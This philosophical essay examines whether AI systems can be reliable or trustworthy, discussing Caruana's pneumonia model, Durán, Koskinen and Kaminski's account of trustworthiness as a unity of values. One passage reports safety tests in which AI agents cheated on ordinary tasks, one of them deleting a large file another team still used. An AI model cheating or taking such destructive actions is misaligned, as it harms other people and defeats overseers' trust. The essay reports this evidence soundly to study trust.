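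The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it. The team chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single number. They could perhaps have fixed the asthma problem in the network too, but Caruana worried about other dangerous patterns that the readable rules had not revealed. Years later, a more accurate but still readable model supported this worry by showing similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about this work, the researchers believe the old network had learned these too.

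More test data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning such patterns gives a model a high test score. The model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under existing care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The ratio of correct classifications therefore measures reliability for one use and may be weak evidence of reliability for another.

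Scientists found the danger by reading a different model and asking doctors about one odd rule, so the case doesn't show that they must understand the whole network. A clinical trial might also have found the danger, but only by putting patients at risk.

### Neither thermometer nor expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, examines what could justify a scientist's belief that deep learning is reliable. Test results alone are not enough, because training can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use, and in some fields rare events are so varied that no test set can cover them. Since the models are opaque, scientists can rarely tell in advance where a given one will fail.

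Scientists have better grounds for believing in their instruments than in neural networks. A Geiger counter works because radiation causes an electrical charge in its tube. People could rely on mercury thermometers even before they had a theory of them, because a physical process connected the mercury with the temperature. No such process connects a network's output with the thing it describes. A simulation has no direct physical connection with its object either, but scientists know which equations it solves, why its numerical methods work, and under what conditions. They know a network's arithmetic, but not what general rules it follows, if any, or where those rules stop applying.

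Scientists also cannot rely on a network as they rely on an expert. A physicist can justifiably accept a theorem on a mathematician's word only because someone has examined the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them like a proof. Techniques for explaining networks mostly show how a model responds to particular inputs, and researchers have to infer from this what it is responding to. That limitation still largely applies to the traces of single answers that Anthropic's researchers published in 2025.

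Duede nevertheless thinks that belief in the reliability of deep learning can be justified, and cites its scientific successes. Philosophers have yet to work out this justification, which would be of a new kind and might rest on experiments with the models themselves. The need for a new kind of justification supports Kaminski's refusal to treat a network like a thermometer. But Duede worries less about simulations than Kaminski does, because their methods rest on principles that scientists can examine even when they can't check every step.

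### What the reliabilists can answer

In *Beyond transparency*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the philosophy of machine learning, Durán (2025) argues that accuracy alone does not make a method reliable. Durán's example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán treats this as about 95% correct, although AUC measures ranking, not the share of correct answers. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime, and because facial features are no basis for calling someone a criminal.

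Durán now groups the evidence for reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy and error rates. The second is how well the algorithm incorporates scientific concepts and expert knowledge. The third is social and includes debate, testing and replication by the scientific community. An algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

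This answers Kaminski's objection to equating trustworthiness with a ratio, since Durán doesn't equate them either. But it makes computational reliabilism less independent of insight. To reject the face classifier, Durán has to consider which features it uses and whether they could be relevant to crime. Durán also counts the pneumonia model as unreliable, because doctors expect predictions to assume the same care for everyone. Yet the doctors could object only because someone had shown them the asthma rule in a readable model. With only the network and its score, they would have had nothing specific to discuss, so Kaminski's objection survives in part.

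The dependence on other people is harder to avoid. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the theory to doctors who work with AI systems. On their definition, a patient is justified in believing that the resulting prediction is adequate if and only if a reliable interaction between doctor and system produced it. The patient doesn't need to know any figures, so it seems not to matter that other people would have to supply them. But two patients could then have the same information, and only the one whose clinic happens to be reliable would be justified. The definition doesn't help either of them decide whether to accept a diagnosis.

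Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend that clinics fill in a checklist reporting, among other things, their error rates, staff training and monitoring. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado had argued that outsiders struggle to diagnose an opaque system's errors. They reply that monitoring and clear rules for updates make failures detectable over time, and that access to the system's inner workings is often optional. But a patient who reads the checklist still has to trust the people who filled it in, and monitoring might have revealed the asthma problem only after doctors had sent asthmatics home. Kaminski's objection therefore still applies to any version of the theory meant to guide people's choices.

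The objection that reliability can be the wrong kind of reason also stands, at least for decisions that hold someone responsible. Reliabilists ask when a person may believe a result, while Kaminski asks what an official can say to the person it affects. Ferrario and colleagues come closest to this question when they imagine a forensic laboratory that compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Its software works only under tested conditions, and a trained examiner checks the recordings and documents each assessment for the court. They argue that these safeguards give judges reason to accept the results. This seems right, but a voice match also links the suspect to the call, much as a fingerprint links a suspect to an object. The lie detector at the border gives only a probability of deceit, and even with a higher detection rate, the traveller would not learn which of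 her answers was false or why anyone should think so.

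## When an AI system can deserve trust: the proposal of 2026

In *Trust in AI: A Unified Approach*, the 2026 chapter for Bücker and colleagues, Kaminski argues that people can do more than rely on machines, although they can't trust a machine as they trust a person. Many philosophers conclude that only reliance is possible, because a machine can't be blamed. A court can question a voice examiner and blame her for careless work, for example, but it can't blame her software.

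Trusting a machine the way we trust a person would be a category mistake, like declaring a rock on the moon bankrupt. When Ben trusts Anna to drive him to the airport, he expects her to care about coming, partly because he is counting on her. A navigation system can't care about anything or accept an obligation. Kaminski suspects that the word "autonomous" obscures this difference. Engineers may call a system autonomous because its developers did not directly set the rules it follows, whereas a person is morally autonomous if she can acknowledge a norm and act on it. Evidential theorists make the corresponding mistake about people by describing a friend in terms that suit a machine or a star.

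The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen avoids the category mistake by describing a kind of trust that doesn't need another person. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, summarises it as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. This seems to fit the experience of climbing, but Koskinen distinguishes such felt trust from justified reliance. A bank clerk who approves whatever a scoring program recommends has the unquestioning attitude whether or not the program is any good. Kaminski's earlier objection to Lagerspetz also applies here, because a climber who has never considered that ropes can break doesn't question the rope either, but out of ignorance rather than trust.

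Ramón Alvarado asks what kind of trust AI deserves. According to Kaminski, Alvarado argues that trust in AI must be purely epistemic because AI mainly serves to improve what people know. Kaminski replies that this confuses what people trust something for with how they trust it. A friend's sincerity also helps people learn the truth, but they don't trust it only in an epistemic sense. Besides, AI systems make decisions as well as provide information. The reply shows that Alvarado's conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true, because a program can't betray someone as a friend can. Kaminski also mentions promises that an AI system is reliable, but people make those promises, not the system.

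### Two ways out

Kaminski thinks reliability can't be all people mean when they discuss whether AI is trustworthy. Few would call a chatbot trustworthy if it reliably deceives its users, or a credit model if it reliably makes unjust decisions. One response is to call the system reliable and its developers or providers trustworthy. Kaminski grants that this may not be entirely wrong. But no developer is present when the model decides on a loan, and applicants count on the system itself to decide fairly and protect their data.

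This objection is fairly weak. A bridge also carries lorries without help from its engineers, yet it seems natural to say that drivers rely on the bridge and trust the engineers. Kaminski still has to explain in what sense the system itself could be trustworthy.

The other way out is to reduce every value to reliability. A fair system would be one that reliably makes fair decisions, and a private one would reliably block unauthorised access. Kaminski objects that this counts failures but doesn't measure how bad they are. In an invented example, system A handles a million requests for patient records and fails ten times, each time publishing patients' HIV test results under their names. System B fails 1,000 times in a million, but each time it reveals only that somebody has an appointment. A is a hundred times less likely to fail, but most patients would probably prefer B.

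A reliabilist could weight the failures. If a published test result counts as 5,000 and a revealed appointment as 1, A scores 50,000 points of harm and B only 1,000. But counting failures can't produce the figure of 5,000. Someone has to judge how much worse one exposure is than the other, and that requires a view about why privacy matters. Kaminski says that anyone who makes this judgment is abandoning reliabilism.

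That seems too quick. Reliability has always meant how often a system produces the *desired* result, and someone has to say what is desired. A reliabilist can take that standard from ethics or law and then measure how often a system meets it. The example shows that we can't tell from a success rate alone which system deserves trust, but measurement still has a large role once people have agreed on what counts as a failure and how serious it is.

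### Healthy food and just rules

Kaminski's own solution starts from a remark by Aristotle about the word "healthy". A body can be healthy, and so can food, but food is healthy in a different sense, because it helps to make a body healthy. People can only explain this second sense by referring to the first.

Kaminski thinks words for virtues work in the same way. Justice is primarily a quality of a person's character, but people also call rules just without supposing that rules have a character. They mean that the rules reliably lead to just decisions, and that this is no accident because the rules came out of deliberation in the spirit of justice. Similarly, a system can deserve trust if people developed it in the spirit of trustworthiness and its design shows this.

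Users don't have to know the developers personally. Kaminski's example is gerrymandering, in which politicians draw voting districts to favour one side. A party with 40% of the votes can win three of five districts if the mapmakers crowd enough of its opponents into the other two. Anyone with the map and the results can see that this is unfair, whoever drew it. Knowing who drew it can give people a reason to look more closely, or help them decide whether the unfairness was a mistake. Similarly, an analyst who finds that a system is unusually hard to hack can conclude that its developers cared about security.

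But a company can design a product well without having good motives. It might make the product secure only because breaches are expensive, like the colleague who is friendly only while the boss is in the room. If good design is enough, the company's motives add nothing, and if motives matter too, an analyst can't always infer them from the design. Motives may plausibly matter because nobody can inspect every future decision, and developers who care about fairness are more likely to have considered cases the inspectors missed. But motives are then evidence of future behaviour on this account, and an evidential theorist would readily accept that.

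### From intentions to behaviour

The analogy has another weakness when the system is a learned model. People can put what they care about directly into the rules they write, but nobody writes a learned model this way. Kaminski notes that developers choose the architecture, the data, the cost function (the measure of error that training reduces) and settings such as the learning rate, but that the model results from training. Developers who want an honest system may therefore get one that cheats.

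Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, illustrates the problem. Its researchers measure how often autonomous AI agents cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, averaged over 25 scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, but hardly wide enough to explain the gap. In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

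Google's developers probably didn't want one model to be honest and the other to cheat. They may have put more work into Gemini 4 Neon, or had better methods by then, so the figures don't prove that intentions make no difference. But someone who knew only that Google meant well could not have told which one would cheat.

Kaminski can answer that good intentions were never supposed to be enough. To find out whether a system makes fair decisions, people ultimately have to examine the decisions, and concern for the relevant virtues must guide both the system's design and its operation. With a learned model, developers might show this concern mainly after training, for example by testing the model and withdrawing it if it cheats. This is a reasonable way to repair the analogy, but it makes success rates important again, because developers need them to find out what they have built.

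### Trustworthiness as a unity

Kaminski concludes that trustworthiness is the unity of the values that matter in a situation, not a separate value alongside fairness, privacy and reliability. The argument draws on how people explain a loss of trust. They say that a friend was not honest, or that a colleague lacked the courage to stand up for them. Nobody says that a friend was honest, brave and fair but not trustworthy. Which values matter depends on the case, and Kaminski thinks this is why official lists of requirements for "trustworthy AI" so often lack a clear order.

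In another chapter for Bücker and colleagues, Kaminski and the philosophers Marcus Düwell and Philipp Richter arrange the values on four levels. Credit scoring, one of their main examples, shows how the levels fit together:

- **Material values** concern what the system is for. A scoring model should help people and businesses to prosper.
- **Formal values** are common moral virtues such as justice and sincerity. The model should distribute credit fairly, and the bank should handle the data honestly.
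- **Enabling values** keep people able to judge and change the system. Düwell, Kaminski and Richter take two kinds from Christoph Hubig. *Option values* preserve alternatives, which disappear if every bank adopts the same model and critics can no longer change anything. *Legacy values* preserve people's ability to act as the same person over time, with standards of their own. A bank that secretly scores people by their browsing history violates these, because people can't take a position on something they don't know about.
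- **Trustworthiness and responsibility** form the unity of all these values.

On this account, a system is trustworthy if and only if it promotes, or at least does not violate, the values on the first three levels. A model that increases prosperity and treats everyone fairly would still be untrustworthy if the bank used it in secret. Elsewhere in the chapter, though, the three authors write of the *degree* to which a system fulfils the relevant values, which would allow a system to be moderately trustworthy.

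Conflicts between values are a bigger difficulty, and calling trustworthiness a unity does not show how to resolve them. For example, to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a bank needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information.

### Who is able to judge?

People can evaluate a credit model only if they know enough about it. An applicant faces model opacity if she can't tell why it turned her down, and pragmatic opacity if she can't tell what credit scoring does to borrowers or whether the effects are good. Düwell, Kaminski and Richter think researchers have concentrated on the model and neglected its effects. For both kinds of opacity, they distinguish explaining from understanding. People can explain something if they can say what actually brought it about. Following Beisbart, they say people understand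 it if they can also anticipate what would happen under different conditions.

| | Explaining | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Naming the factors that led to a particular rejection | Anticipating the result if the applicant had two children instead of three, or lived in Bonn instead of Gelsenkirchen |
| Its effects | Saying why fewer older people have applied for credit since scoring began | Anticipating how a different weighting of the factors would affect small businesses or families |

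A bank can partly make up for not understanding its model by entering an application again with, for example, two children instead of three to see whether the decision changes. This isn't understanding by Feynman's test, but it may satisfy the applicant. Nobody can rerun a whole society with a different scoring model, so pragmatic opacity may be the harder problem, and explaining individual rejections does little to reduce it. But people have never fully understood the effects of any major technology in advance, so it is reasonable to expect only partial understanding.

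The capacity approach comes from this concern. Most AI guidelines list desirable properties that people should check a system for. Düwell, Kaminski and Richter first ask whether anyone can check for them. They hold that reasonable trust in a system requires the capacity to understand, at least in principle, how it works and how it bears on the values at stake.

How much capacity people need depends on their role. The volume's editors draw a comparison with voters, who must be able to read the election notice, choose a party and find the polling station, but needn't know how officials count the votes. Likewise, a loan applicant needs to know that a model scored her and how to object, but not how to train a network. Someone at the bank needs the time and knowledge to take her objection seriously.

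The same applies to responsibility, which the three authors express as a formula: A is responsible for X to B by appeal to Z. For example, a bank (A) is responsible to an applicant (B) for a rejection (X) by appeal to a standard of fair lending (Z). People may not have agreed on a standard for a new kind of system yet, so the bank and the applicant must be able to work out what Z should be.

### Institutions and the circle of trust

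Kaminski admits that this task overwhelms individuals. Even experts often can't say what a fair decision is without relying on a disputed theory. For instance, if two groups of loan applicants default at different rates, a bank usually can't both approve the same share of each group and hold everyone to the same level of risk. Familiarity helps people judge a colleague, but it helps less with opaque products that change quickly and are heavily marketed.

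A single central authority could not keep up with all the new systems either. Düwell, Kaminski and Richter therefore want digital governance to create channels of communication and "spaces for reflection" that connect individuals with organisations. They don't describe these in detail. Examples for credit scoring might be consumer groups that collect complaints, auditors with access to the models, and a regulator that can order changes. Kaminski concludes that AI ethics is ultimately AI politics.

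But people who depend on an auditor have to trust the auditor. Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they stay out of training data. This protects the results but also stops outsiders from checking the tasks. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, as Faisal reports. Another organisation could audit Gray Swan, but the public would then have to trust that organisation.

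In the 2023 lecture *Trust and AI*, Kaminski had already argued that people can't escape this circle and have to deal with it, though the circle is less of a problem inside trustworthy networks. The lecture compares this with a change in the theory of knowledge. Foundationalists think justified beliefs rest on a secure base, while coherentists think beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Kaminski adds that even judging whether beliefs fit together takes trust.

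Kaminski's networks share a well-known weakness of coherentism, which is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. The people who dismissed Obama's birth certificate as a fraud could also trust one another. Something else has to distinguish a good network from a closed one, and Koskinen's description of science suggests an answer. Scientists are supposed to document their work so that other experts can check it if necessary. Peer review, training and open criticism also help catch mistakes. Reviewers can be careless or dishonest too, so these measures don't remove the need for trust, but they give people a better chance of discovering that they have trusted the wrong person.

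Koskinen doubts that opaque AI fits into such a network. Scientists could always use an instrument they didn't understand, as long as somebody understood it, took responsibility for it and deserved their trust. With an essentially opaque model, there is no such person. Koskinen considers three responses and finds that all conflict with the usual view of trust in science. Scientists could settle for reliability, or for a weaker kind of trust that can apply to machines, but this ignores why research groups need trust between responsible people. They could treat the model as a kind of agent, but they couldn't hold it responsible. Or they could treat a scientist and a model as one extended agent. The scientist would then take responsibility for the whole, including the part she can't follow.

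Kaminski could reply that people can take responsibility without understanding everything. A laboratory can answer for how it trained and tested a model, what uses it allowed, and what it did when it found errors. This is probably his best reply, and a bank could say much the same to a rejected applicant. But the capacity approach seems to require more. If nobody in the network understands the model well enough to judge the system, people don't yet have good reason to trust it by Kaminski's own standard, even if everyone who built and tested it is honest.
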